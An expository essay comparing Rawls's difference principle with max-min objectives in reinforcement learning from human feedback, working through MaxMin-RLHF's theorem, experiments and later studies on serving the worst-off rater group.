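# Rawls's difference principle and the worst-off group's reward in training AI from human feedback

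## Learning rewards from groups, and three rules about the worst off

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between answers. A developer collects the choices, fits a scoring function to them, called a reward, and then trains the model to produce answers that score well. Developers usually fit one reward to everyone's choices combined. Since 2024 some researchers have instead fitted a separate reward to each group of raters. A group reward is the model's expected score under the reward fitted to that group's choices. These researchers train one model to make the lowest group reward as high as possible, an objective called max-min.

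The objective looks much like the difference principle, which the American philosopher John Rawls proposed for the institutions of a society in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The principle permits social and economic inequalities only where they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, within limits that his prior principles set. Both the objective and the principle give priority to the worst off, but they may differ in who counts as the worst off, and a good argument for one doesn't necessarily support the other.

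### From choices to a reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the group objective to language models. They describe ordinary RLHF in three steps.

The first is supervised tuning. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good examples of the task, such as dialogue or summaries. The result is the reference model.

Reward learning comes next. The reference model writes two answers to the same prompt, a rater picks the better one, and the developer repeats this over many prompts and raters. A second model then learns to give every answer a number, r, that accounts for the choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

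P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂. If the two answers have equal scores, each is chosen half the time. A lead of 1 means the higher-scoring answer is chosen 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 raises this to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities.

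The last step is policy training ("policy" is the field's word for the model considered as a chooser of answers). The developer now adjusts the language model itself to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the language model could raise its score by drifting into text that no rater judged, because the reward model has learned from only a limited sample of answers. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is small, a modest difference in reward produces a very large difference in behaviour. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*,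 a survey of how RLHF combines conflicting judgments, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn that policy training can magnify errors that looked minor when the reward was learned.

### One reward for two groups

Suppose raters compare two comments on a film, one warm and long, the other neutral and short. Four fifths of the raters belong to a group that likes warmth and picks the warm comment nine times in ten. The rest belong to a group that likes brevity and picks the short comment nine times in ten. If a developer pools the choices, the warm comment wins with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward model learns this weighted average in general, with each group weighted by its share of the data. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 74% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, in favour of the warm comment.

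That gap fits neither group. The majority's choices imply a gap of about 2.2 in favour of the warm comment, and the minority's imply an equal gap in favour of the other. Policy training then amplifies the averaged preference. If the reference model produces the two comments equally often and β is 0.25, the trained model gives the warm comment 98.5% of the time, so the fifth of raters who prefer the other comment almost never get it.

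The max-min objective instead selects a model that produces each comment half the time. Suppose each group's less-liked comment scores 0 and its favourite 2.2. (The zero is a convention, since raters' choices determine only the difference between scores.) The model trained on the pooled reward gets an average score of about 2.16 from the majority and 0.03 from the minority. The half-and-half model gets 1.1 from both, and any other mixture would give one group less. However, the average over all raters falls from 1.74 to 1.1.

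The numbers in this case are invented, but Chakraborty and colleagues ran an experiment with the same structure. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on film-review text with simulated preferences, where 80% of the data favoured positive sentiment and 20% favoured brevity. Under a single reward, the model learned to write text that was very positive but long.

A single reward can rank an answer first even when most raters prefer another. Halpern and colleagues state a theorem that, with unlimited data and a reward free to take any value for each answer, the learned reward ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to a random alternative. For example, there might be six answers, with four in five raters ranking A first and B second, and the rest ranking B first and A last. Answer A beats each of the other five with probability 0.8,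 so its score is 0.80. Answer B beats A with probability only 0.2 but always beats the other four, so its score is 0.84. The single reward therefore ranks B first, although 80% of raters prefer A to B.

Averaging can therefore protect a minority when somebody has written a good compromise, but in the film case nobody had. The protection is also easy to lose. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments first keep only the majority verdict on each pair of answers and discard the rest as noise. Answer A then wins all five of its contests and ranks first again.

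### Three rules that attend to the lowest value

Three older rules also look at the lowest of several values, and people often use their names interchangeably.

Under the maximin rule, a person choosing under uncertainty takes the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, illustrates it with a table of gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars, for three decisions under three possible circumstances. The first decision yields −7, 8 or 12, the second −8, 7 or 14, and the third −5, 6 or 8. The rule selects the third because its worst outcome, a loss of $500, is the smallest of the three worst-case losses. If the circumstances were equally likely, the third decision would also have the lowest average gain, $300 against $433 for each of the others, but the rule takes no account of probabilities. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of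 choice*, calls it an extremely risk-averse standard, and Rawls thought it unsuitable as a general guide.

The egalitarian rule belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Under this rule, society picks the alternative that gives the worst-off person the most utility, a number for how well a person fares. If one policy leaves two people with utilities of 3 and 4, and another leaves them with 2 and 20, the rule selects the first. Alternatives with the same minimum rank equally, so utilities of 0, 100 and 100 rank no higher than 0, 0 and 0. Leximin, a refinement that the economist Amartya Sen introduced in 1970, breaks such ties by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on.

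Rawls applied the difference principle to the basic structure of society, which he considered the subject of justice. By this he meant a society's main political and economic institutions taken together as one scheme, including the constitution, the markets, the property system and the family. These institutions shape what people can expect from life from birth. Rawls compared the prospects of people in different social positions, such as entrepreneurs and unskilled workers. In his view, an entrepreneur's better prospects are just only if lowering them would make the unskilled worker's prospects even worse.

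Rawls measured people's prospects by an index of primary goods rather than by happiness. Primary goods are things that citizens need whatever their aims: rights, liberties, opportunities, powers of office, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. The choice of measure can change who counts as worst off. A rich man whom nothing pleases might have the lowest utility in his society but would be far from the bottom by primary goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* limits the principle's scope to some of these goods, namely income, wealth, and powers and positions of office. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority, so nobody may trade them for a higher income for the worst off.

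Rawls argued for his principles with a thought experiment called the original position. People who will live together must agree on the principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance that hides their class, their talents and even what they will value in life, so nobody can design a principle to favour his own case. Rawls held that the principles they would accept are the principles of justice.

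| | Object of choice | Who chooses | The lowest of what | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin rule | One option among several with uncertain results | A single decision-maker | The possible outcomes of each option | The chooser's own gains and losses |
| Egalitarian rule | A social alternative, such as a policy or an allocation | Society, or whoever acts for it | The individuals in society | Utility, on a scale that allows comparison between people |
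| Difference principle | Economic institutions, once basic liberties and fair opportunity are secure | Legislators, under a principle the parties in the original position would accept | Social positions | Expected share of primary goods |
| Max-min over group rewards | The behaviour of one language model | The developer | Groups of raters | Expected score from a reward fitted to each group's choices |

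The maximin rule differs most from the other rows in the table. A person who follows it faces several possible outcomes, only one of which will happen. The other rows concern people or groups who all live with the result at the same time. When a model neglects raters who like short answers, those raters are actually getting poor service, so even a developer less worried about risk can't discount it as a remote possibility.

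### Two separate mistakes

The first row and the third are nonetheless easy to confuse because of the original position. Someone who does not know which place in society will be his can treat the places as possible outcomes of a gamble. If he is cautious enough to apply the maximin rule, he will look for the society whose lowest place is best, which is close to what the difference principle requires. The difference principle can then easily seem to be just the maximin rule applied to societies, and its justification to depend on extreme caution about risk.

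The economist John Harsanyi attacked Rawls along this line in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). He approved of the original position, and pointed out that he had used the idea before Rawls did, but he objected to the maximin rule that Rawls joined to it. In his best-known example, a person in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the flight carries a tiny chance of death, the maximin rule requires staying in New York, which is absurd. The example is a strong objection to the maximin rule as a general guide to life, but it damages the difference principle only so far as the principle depends on that rule.

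Rawls's own use of "maximin" makes it somewhat understandable that readers confuse his equity criterion with the rule for choice under uncertainty. *A Theory of Justice* uses the maximin rule as a device for setting out the argument from the original position, and Rawls (1974) used the word in the title of an article about distributive equity, *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, though in that article he called the criterion and the rule "two very different things".

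Treating max-min over group rewards as an application of the difference principle is a different mistake, if it is one, because it infers a shared principle from a shared formula. A person can make either mistake without the other. For example, a reader who knows that Rawls was not offering a rule for gamblers may still call a training objective Rawlsian because it maximises the minimum.

The max-min formula can be used even where no question of justice between people arises. *Projection Optimization* (2025), a paper on training with several rewards at once, treats max-min RLHF as the limiting case of a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. At p = 1 the family gives the ordinary average, and as p falls, lower scores count for more. With equal weights, scores of 1 and 4 average to 2.5 at p = 1, 1.6 at p = −1 and 1 at p = −∞, where only the minimum counts. The paper also applies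 this limit to the several objectives of a single user who wants a model with no obvious drawback on any of them. The mathematics is the same in that case, although nobody is better or worse off than anybody else.

MaxMin-RLHF does not make the mistake. Chakraborty and colleagues say they took their objective from the egalitarian rule, which they credit to Sen, and they never mention Rawls. They adapt the rule by applying it to the worst-served group instead of the worst-off individual. Because the egalitarian rule is also called the "Rawlsian rule", an objective based on it can come to be called Rawlsian too. The dispute is therefore as much about how people describe and defend such objectives as about what the paper says. A developer who defends a model as Rawlsian is relying on reasons that Rawls gave for institutions people are born into.

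## The designers' case: raise the reward of the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues defend max-min without a theory of just institutions. They argue that ordinary RLHF serves small and unusual groups badly because it fits a single reward to everyone's choices, and they support this criticism with a theorem and several experiments. They propose that a developer who can offer only one model should train it for whichever group it serves worst. They justify this remedy mainly by appealing to the egalitarian rule, citing the 2017 edition of Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*.

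### How a single reward averages its raters

During training, a reward model incurs a penalty for every recorded choice, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that choice. If 74% of the choices favour one of two answers, the total penalty is smallest when the model gives that answer a probability of 74%. Nothing in this calculation depends on who made each choice. A population of mildly favourable raters therefore produces the same reward as a population split into two determined camps. Chakraborty and colleagues write the pooled probability as

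p(y₁ over y₂) = Σᵤ η(u) × pᵤ(y₁ over y₂)

where pᵤ is the probability that a member of group u prefers y₁, and η(u) is the group's share of the feedback. This share need not match the group's share of the people who use the model. If a group makes up half the users but supplies a twentieth of the comparisons, its preferences count for a twentieth.

The formula averages raters' choices, which can rank answers differently from averaging their rewards. Suppose four fifths of raters mildly prefer answer A and choose it 65% of the time, while the rest choose answer B 99% of the time. Answer A wins 52% of the pooled comparisons, so the single reward ranks it first. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, the majority's choices imply a reward gap of 0.62 in favour of A, and the minority's imply a gap of 4.6 in favour of B. The weighted average of the two groups' rewards therefore puts B ahead by 0.42.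 A developer could reject the pooled reward for this reason and still want to maximise an average. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) offers a way to recover the average preference of anonymous raters by also recording how long each choice takes.

### The alignment gap

Chakraborty and colleagues measure the harm to a group by comparing the pooled model with a hypothetical model trained on that group's reward alone. They score each model by the group's reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and call the difference between the two scores the alignment gap. In the invented film case, the gap is about 0.01 for the majority, who liked the warm comment, and 2.14 for the minority, who liked the short one.

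The theorem gives a lower bound on this gap. It uses the total variation distance between two groups' choice probabilities, which for a single pair of answers is just the difference between the two probabilities. The film groups choose the warm comment with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so they are 0.8 apart. A group's distinctiveness, ε, is the amount by which it stands farther from some group j than any other group does. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them. A preliminary lemma then bounds how far the pooled reward's parameters lie from the group's own:

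distance ≥ ε × (1 − η(u)) / 4D

D is a cap on the size of the numerical features that represent an answer inside the reward model. In the film case, ε × (1 − η(u)) is 0.64 for the minority and 0.16 for the majority. These equal the distances from the pooled probability of 0.74 to the minority's probability of 0.1 and the majority's of 0.9.

The proof of the theorem bounds the alignment gap by the square of the distance in the lemma, which gives

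alignment gap ≥ C × ε² × (1 − η(u))²

where C is a positive constant that depends on the drift penalty and on how the reward model represents answers. The theorem as printed leaves out both squares. Because ε × (1 − η(u)) lies between 0 and 1, the squared version is smaller, so the proof supports a weaker guarantee than the printed one. The direction is the same in both. In the film case the bound is sixteen times higher for the minority than for the majority.

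The bound rises as a group's share of the feedback falls, but this effect soon levels off. A fall from 20% to 1% raises (1 − η(u))² only from 0.64 to 0.98. The effect of distinctiveness doesn't level off, since doubling ε always quadruples the bound. So for a group that is already small, the bound depends mostly on how unusual its preferences are.

The theorem doesn't cover every small group, because Chakraborty and colleagues identify the minority in their proof by its distance from the other groups rather than by its size. Suppose three groups choose the warm comment 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. The middle group is never the farthest from any other group, so its ε is not positive and the theorem sets no minimum for its gap, however small the group is. Pooling the feedback can still misrepresent it. If the group at 90% supplies four fifths of the feedback and the others a tenth each, the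 pooled probability is 78%, far from the middle group's 50%.

Chakraborty and colleagues call the theorem an impossibility result. It rules out a model trained on the pooled reward serving a distinctive group as well as a model made for that group alone. When groups conflict, however, no single model can serve all of them that well. In the film case, max-min selects a half-and-half model that leaves each group with a gap of about 0.93. This divides the loss evenly, whereas pooling put nearly all of it on the minority, and it lowers the sum of the two gaps from 2.16 to 1.85.

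The theorem is thus a reason to stop pooling. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that learning a separate reward for each group doesn't settle how one model should serve them all. They use the egalitarian rule to decide this, so anyone who doubts that rule can accept the theorem and still reject max-min.

### The objective

They want the model π that achieves

max over π of { min over groups u of E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ reference) }

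To apply the formula to a model, the developer averages each group's reward for an answer y to a prompt x over all the prompts and the answers the model might produce. The model's score is the lowest of these averages minus the drift penalty, and the developer looks for the model with the highest score. The penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which group comes lowest. It only limits how far training may move the model to raise that group's reward. Comparing the averages also assumes that a reward of 1 means the same for every group, which is a large assumption when the rewards are learned from separate sets of choices.

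Max-min averages each group's reward over all prompts before taking the minimum, so a gain on one prompt can offset a group's loss on another. Suppose there are two groups and two equally common kinds of prompt, medical questions and film questions. By the first group's reward, model X scores 0 on medical questions and 4 on film questions. By the second group's reward, it scores 2 on both. Model Y scores 1.9 on both kinds of question for both groups. Each group's average is 2 under X and 1.9 under Y, so max-min selects X if the drift penalties are equal, even though X's medical answers suit the first group far worse than Y's.

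A stricter objective would take the lowest score on each prompt and average those scores. Model X would get 1 and model Y would get 1.9, so this objective would choose Y instead. "Worst-served" in MaxMin-RLHF therefore means worst served on average across whatever mixture of prompts the developer trains on. If medical questions were rarer in that mixture, bad medical answers would lower a group's average score even less.

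### Finding the groups and training for the lowest

Developers seldom know in advance which raters belong together. To group the raters they need rewards that describe each group's taste, but to learn those rewards they need the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues break the circle with a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between two guesses:

1. The developer decides how many groups there will be and starts with one rough reward model for each.
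2. Every rater joins the group whose reward model best predicts that rater's recorded choices. Suppose a rater made three choices. If one reward model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the product is 0.432. If another gave them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the product is 0.105, so the rater joins the first model's group.
3. The developer retrains each reward model on the choices of the raters now in its group.
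4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the groups stop changing.

The procedure groups raters who make similar choices, whatever else they have in common. It needs several choices from each rater and a record of who made them, but Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM-X* that most early RLHF datasets lack stable identifiers for raters.

The number of groups matters too. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) tested this clustering step and found that two clusters improved on a single pooled reward, but performance fell again with three or five. One likely reason is that each reward model then had fewer raters to learn from. The procedure may also have settled on a poor grouping, since it can stop when no single step improves the grouping, even if a much better one exists.

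Once the group rewards are available, the developer trains the language model in rounds. In each round, the developer estimates the current model's average reward for every group and finds the lowest. The developer then updates the model to raise that group's reward minus the drift penalty, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method that changes a model in small steps. A different group may have the lowest reward in the next round.

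In the film case, a model that starts out producing the warm comment 70% of the time scores 1.54 for the majority and 0.66 for the minority, so the first updates favour the short comment. Once the model produces the short comment more than half the time, the majority becomes the lowest-scoring group and the updates reverse, so training hovers around an even mixture. Group size does not affect these updates, so a group with 1% of the raters determines their direction for as long as its score is lowest.

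### The experiments of 2024

In the smaller experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues tested GPT-2 on film reviews, using preferences they generated by rule. The majority preferred whichever of two texts a sentiment classifier rated more positive, and the minority always preferred the shorter one. Training on the pooled reward produced text that was very positive but long, while max-min training on the same preferences produced text that was both positive and short.

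This result is encouraging for max-min, but the test was easier than the invented film case because it allowed a compromise. A review can be both positive and short, so a model could please the minority without much loss to the majority.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups whose tastes conflicted more sharply than in the smaller experiment. GPT-4 simulated the raters, following a one-sentence instruction for each group. Each group had 40 raters, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The clustering procedure, set to find two groups, placed every rater correctly after four rounds.

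Chakraborty and colleagues first tested how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices as the mix of raters changed. They used the pair P1, in which group P1A wants answers that an elementary school child could understand and group P1B wants answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow.

| Ratio of P1A to P1B raters | Accuracy for P1A | Accuracy for P1B |
|---|---|---|
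| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Most of the drop in accuracy for P1B had occurred by a ratio of 2:1, where the single reward predicted the group's choices slightly worse than guessing. Moving to 10:1 lowered accuracy by only another seven points. With the even mixture, accuracy averaged 0.686 across the groups. When two groups disagree about a pair of answers, a single reward can match only one group's choice. The average therefore suggests that, if both groups judged similar pairs, they agreed on at least 37% of them despite their opposite instructions.

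They then trained language models on these rewards and compared each model's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. GPT-4 judged which answer better suited a group's taste. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference to the group. Group A is the majority in every uneven mixture.

| Group and its taste | Max-min | Pooled 1:1 | Pooled 2:1 | Pooled 6:1 | Pooled 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
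| P1A, simple | 57.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 54.81 | 55.11 |
| P1B, expert | 60.00 | 51.97 | 44.00 | 48.00 | 45.08 |
| P2A, concise | 54.50 | 53.73 | 55.55 | 52.14 | 53.96 |
| P2B, informative | 56.00 | 54.00 | 51.72 | 49.40 | 45.98 |
| P3A, friendly and funny | 57.78 | 55.85 | 55.56 | 58.06 | 56.00 |
| P3B, unfriendly | 55.56 | 52.62 | 48.89 | 46.67 | 45.00 |

Max-min gave the B groups a higher win rate than pooling in all twelve comparisons. In eight of the nine uneven mixtures, pooling left the minority's win rate below 50%, so its members would have been better off with the original model. The majority lost very little under max-min. The A groups did better than under pooling in nine of the twelve comparisons. In the other three, P1A did slightly worse at 2:1, P2A lost about a point at the same ratio, and P3A did slightly worse at 6:1.

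Comparing P1B's 60.00 under max-min with its 45.08 under pooling at 10:1 overstates what the objective contributed, because the max-min rewards came from evenly divided raters and the pooled reward came from heavily skewed data. Against the even mixture, which is a fairer baseline, max-min gained about eight points for P1B, two for P2B and three for P3B. With 50 prompts, chance alone moves a win rate by about seven points either way, so none of these gains is convincing by itself, but their consistent direction across the three pairs is stronger evidence.

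GPT-4 was also both rater and judge. The win rates therefore measure how well a model satisfied GPT-4's reading of a one-sentence instruction, and real people are harder to predict. Kirk and colleagues used a later model, GPT-4o, to simulate particular people from their profiles and conversations. It picked a person's favourite among four models 40.1% of the time, against 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. The simulated users were also much more alike than the real ones, which would make groups look more uniform than they are.

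### When the worst-served group is also small

The large experiment did not test max-min on skewed data, the situation that motivates the method. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested this in *SharedRep-RLHF* by rerunning the film-review test with smaller and smaller minorities. They found that the minority had to account for about a fifth of the data before max-min brought it near parity with the majority.

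In a second version of the test, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser degree, short. A model trained with max-min on the true group rewards scored 0.808 for the minority. With learned rewards, the score was 0.673 when the minority supplied 20% of the data and 0.590 when it supplied 1%.

The weakness of MaxMin-RLHF is in the learned reward rather than in the rule. It fits each group's reward only to that group's choices, and the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of choices. A group with a twentieth as much data as another has a margin about four and a half times as wide. Training may correctly identify such a group as the worst served and then push the model towards a poor estimate of what its members want.

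Mukherjee and colleagues keep the max-min objective but change how the rewards are learned. Their reward models have a shared layer trained on everyone's choices and a small separate part for each group, so a minority benefits from any tastes it shares with the others. When the minority's share was 1%, this raised its score from 0.590 to 0.687. On school mathematics problems, the shared layer helped when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but the original method did better at 15% and 20%. A group with enough data of its own can therefore be better off with a reward learned only from that data.

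### Averaging in the studies of 2026

GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B are small models by current standards, but *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that greater reward model capacity cannot solve the problem of mixed preferences and can make part of it worse. The argument is based on cycles in majority preferences. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A's reward would have to exceed B's by ln 2, or about 0.69, B's would have to exceed C's by the same amount, and so would C's over A's. No three numbers can do this, because the three differences must add up to zero.

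A coarse reward model may miss the cycle because it doesn't distinguish between some of the answers. A more detailed model does distinguish between them, but no single score can fit all the resulting comparisons. In tests on synthetic data and three real datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total error at an intermediate level of detail. Giving each group a separate reward avoids the problem in this example because each group's ranking is consistent, but the conflict returns when one model then has to serve all three groups.

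Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, treat averaging raters' preferences as a procedural fault. They consider a training objective unfair if the way it is built systematically disadvantages some group, whatever the developer does to the outputs later. They simulated 60 raters, who made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. A third of the raters preferred concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. They trained one reward model on all the choices, then sorted the raters into three clusters and trained a separate reward model for each.

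Separation raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 points to 9.6. The two groups that had done badly under the pooled reward gained 27.6 and 32.8 points. The group that had done best gained 7.3 points and ended with the lowest accuracy of the three.

Gopinadh and colleagues describe the favoured group as the majority, but all three groups had 20 raters, so group size alone can't explain why the pooled reward served one group better. A developer who recruits equal numbers of raters from each group could see the same result. The size of the improvement is less informative, because the pooled baseline, a simple statistical model, was less than 50% accurate and had learned almost nothing useful about these preferences. The study also didn't train a language model on the learned rewards, so it supports separate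 rewards but doesn't test whether a developer should then maximise the lowest one.

The best evidence from real people is more favourable to pooling. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated models' answers two years earlier. Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one model on everyone's earlier ratings combined and another to adapt to each individual. On a 100-point scale, people rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the original model and the personalised one 5.8 points above it. The researchers had thought that training on people with conflicting preferences might dilute the benefit for each of them, but they found little sign of this.

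They suggest that people share enough preferences for most to gain from pooled training. The topics people raise may also give the pooled model some indirect information about what they like. But part of its advantage came from writing longer answers, which doesn't help people who want short ones. The ratings are also averages over all participants, and a small group can suffer without changing an average much. If one person in twenty had rated the pooled model 20 points below the personalised one and everyone else had rated the two equally, the average difference would have been one point.

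## The case for calling the objective Rawlsian

Chakraborty and colleagues defended max-min without mentioning Rawls, but a developer could reasonably call it Rawlsian. Max-min ranks arrangements much as the difference principle does, and economists have attached Rawls's name to it since the 1970s.

### What the two rules share

The max-min objective and the difference principle both rank arrangements by how well the worst-off group does. Suppose a developer can choose among three models, which give two groups rewards of 2 and 2, 5 and 3, or 9 and 2.5. Max-min selects the second model because its lowest reward, 3, is higher than the lowest reward in either of the others. If the same numbers were the expectations of skilled and unskilled workers under three economic systems, the difference principle would select the second system. Both rules allow the inequality between 5 and 3 because the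 worse-off group gets more than it would under the equal option.

Both also rule out the third option, although it has the highest average. Compared with the second, it gives the better-off group 4 more and the worse-off group 0.5 less, and no gain to the better-off group could make up for that loss. Rawls objected to utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total or average welfare, because it allows such trades. Chakraborty and colleagues object to pooled rewards on similar grounds, since a large majority's preferences can outweigh a small group's.

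Rawls's own diagram of his principle also suits the objective. In *A Theory of Justice* he plots one representative person's expectations against another's and draws L-shaped lines through arrangements that are equally just. Each line has its corner where the two people have equal expectations. Moving outward along either arm improves only one person's expectations, which Rawls counts as no gain in justice. These lines are the contours of min(x₁, x₂), the formula that max-min applies to group rewards. A developer could put two groups' rewards on the axes and, leaving aside the drift penalty, use the same diagram to find the max-min model. In the film case, the available models lie on a straight line from (2.2, 0) to (0, 2.2), and the highest L that touches this line has its corner at (1.1, 1.1).

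A defender of the label can add that naming a formula after someone doesn't commit anyone to that person's theory. Researchers call the product of people's utilities the Nash product, after John Nash, who used it in 1950 to analyse bargaining between two people. A hospital that used it to allocate beds would not be claiming that its patients were bargaining. "Rawlsian" could likewise mean just "ranked by the minimum".

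Calling the objective "Rawlsian" can also make its value judgment easier to notice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a developer who trains on pooled choices adopts a rule for combining preferences without stating it, and lists MaxMin-RLHF among the methods that make the rule more explicit. A reader who sees the word "Rawlsian" knows at once that the objective doesn't judge models by their average reward.

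### From a principle to a formula

When *A Theory of Justice* appeared, economists were used to judging policies by adding up individual advantages, and they took the difference principle as a rival formula. Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, recount the debate that followed. Kenneth Arrow, Richard Musgrave and Harsanyi were among the critics, while Edmund Phelps and Sen were more sympathetic. In the economists' notation the principle became

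W = min(U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ)

where W is the welfare of society and each U is one person's utility. Rawls encouraged the translation by ranking allocations according to the position of the worst off, though he objected to naming his principle after the maximin rule.

Arrow and Sidney Alexander proposed power functions as alternatives, with an adjustable exponent like the one in the averages described earlier. The utilitarian average and the "Rawlsian" minimum could then be two ends of one scale. Social choice theorists later studied the axioms behind leximin, and public economists used the minimum to design taxes. Encyclopedias now give "Rawlsian rule" as another name for the egalitarian rule.

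Economists' version of Rawls's principle replaced primary goods with utility. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, still presents Rawls as holding that society should measure its welfare by "the minimum personal welfare", though a footnote adds that Rawls applied his argument only to primary goods. An economist can therefore summarize Rawls's view with the utility formula while knowing that Rawls wanted to measure primary goods.

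Computer scientists adopted the formula and changed the measure again. In research on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, the worst-off group is the one for which the program makes the largest errors. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of this work, calls methods that reduce the worst-served subgroup's error "Rawlsian-based approaches". *Welfare-Centric Clustering* (2025), on sorting data points into clusters fairly, introduces a "Rawlsian (egalitarian) objective" as one of the two most standard objectives in welfare economics. This objective minimises the largest disutility of any group, where disutility rises with distance.

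### A careful modern case

Mongin and Pivato keep much more of Rawls's theory than the bare formula. Their numbers represent resources, and they warn that economists long missed an essential point by reading Rawls's measure as utility. They assume that a society has secured equal liberty and fair opportunity before it applies the difference principle. They acknowledge departing from Rawls, who refused to test the principle on small-scale cases, because they think a small example can be informative if it represents a type of society.

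Their example has two people and an economy with a three-in-ten chance of bad times and a seven-in-ten chance of good times. Under laissez-faire, the first person loses 1 in bad times, perhaps through illness or unemployment, and gains 4 in good times, while the second gets 2.5 either way. Under social insurance, the first person gets 1 in bad times and 3 in good times, while the second always gets 2.

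A society that wants to favour the worst off can calculate in two ways. If it averages each person's income over the two states and then takes the lower average, laissez-faire scores 2.5 and social insurance 2. If it takes the lower income in each state and then averages, laissez-faire scores 1.45 and social insurance 1.7. The society would therefore choose laissez-faire under the first method and social insurance under the second, although both methods take a minimum.

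Max-min over group rewards follows the first method, but averages over prompts instead of states of the economy. The analogy is imperfect because only one state of the economy will occur, while users will send many different prompts. Still, a developer who calls the objective Rawlsian has chosen one of two possible versions, and the name doesn't justify that choice.

Mongin and Pivato recommend a weighted mixture of the two methods because each ignores something an egalitarian cares about. Suppose two people take turns at being poor under a policy. If we average first, that policy ranks as highly as one that keeps them equal in every state. If we take the minimum first, it ranks no higher than one that leaves the same person poor in every state.

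The mixture would reverse max-min's choice between the two models compared earlier on medical and film questions. Model X scored 2 by the first method and 1 by the second, and model Y scored 1.9 by both. An equal mixture gives X 1.5 and Y 1.9, so it selects Y.

### Three uses of the name

Technical papers most often use "Rawlsian" as shorthand for the formula. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, study how hospitals should ration treatment in normal times and in emergencies. Suppose two patients, whose chances of survival are 20% and 60%, both need the only ventilator, which would multiply either one's chance by 1.5. Treating the weaker patient makes the chances 30% and 60%, while treating the stronger makes them 20% and 90%. Treating the stronger patient gives the higher average, but what the paper calls "the Rawlsian criterion" would give the ventilator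 to the weaker.

Echenique and colleagues place this criterion at one end of a range. A planner starts with a set of permitted weightings of the people affected and scores each policy by the weighting that gives it the lowest score. If the set contains only equal weights, the score is the average. If it contains every weighting, the score is the minimum, because all the weight falls on the worst-off person.

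Rawls would have rejected the ventilator as a test of his principle. According to Mongin and Pivato, Harsanyi raised small-scale cases against him, including how doctors should allocate medical resources, and Rawls replied that the principle was meant for the basic structure of society. But Echenique and colleagues' use of "Rawlsian" is harmless, because they could replace it with "minimum" throughout without weakening their argument.

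However, "Rawlsian" can also become shorthand for measures that don't match the formula. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) searched for written rules that help six language-model agents cooperate in a simulated world. They mention "Rawlsian functions that prioritize the worst-off" and give the usual formula, W = min U. Their own score for a society includes the share of agents who survive, which they say reflects Rawlsian concern for the least advantaged. But this share is an average, since every survivor counts equally. It also didn't affect the ranking of their three cooperative rule sets, because a third of the agents survived under each.

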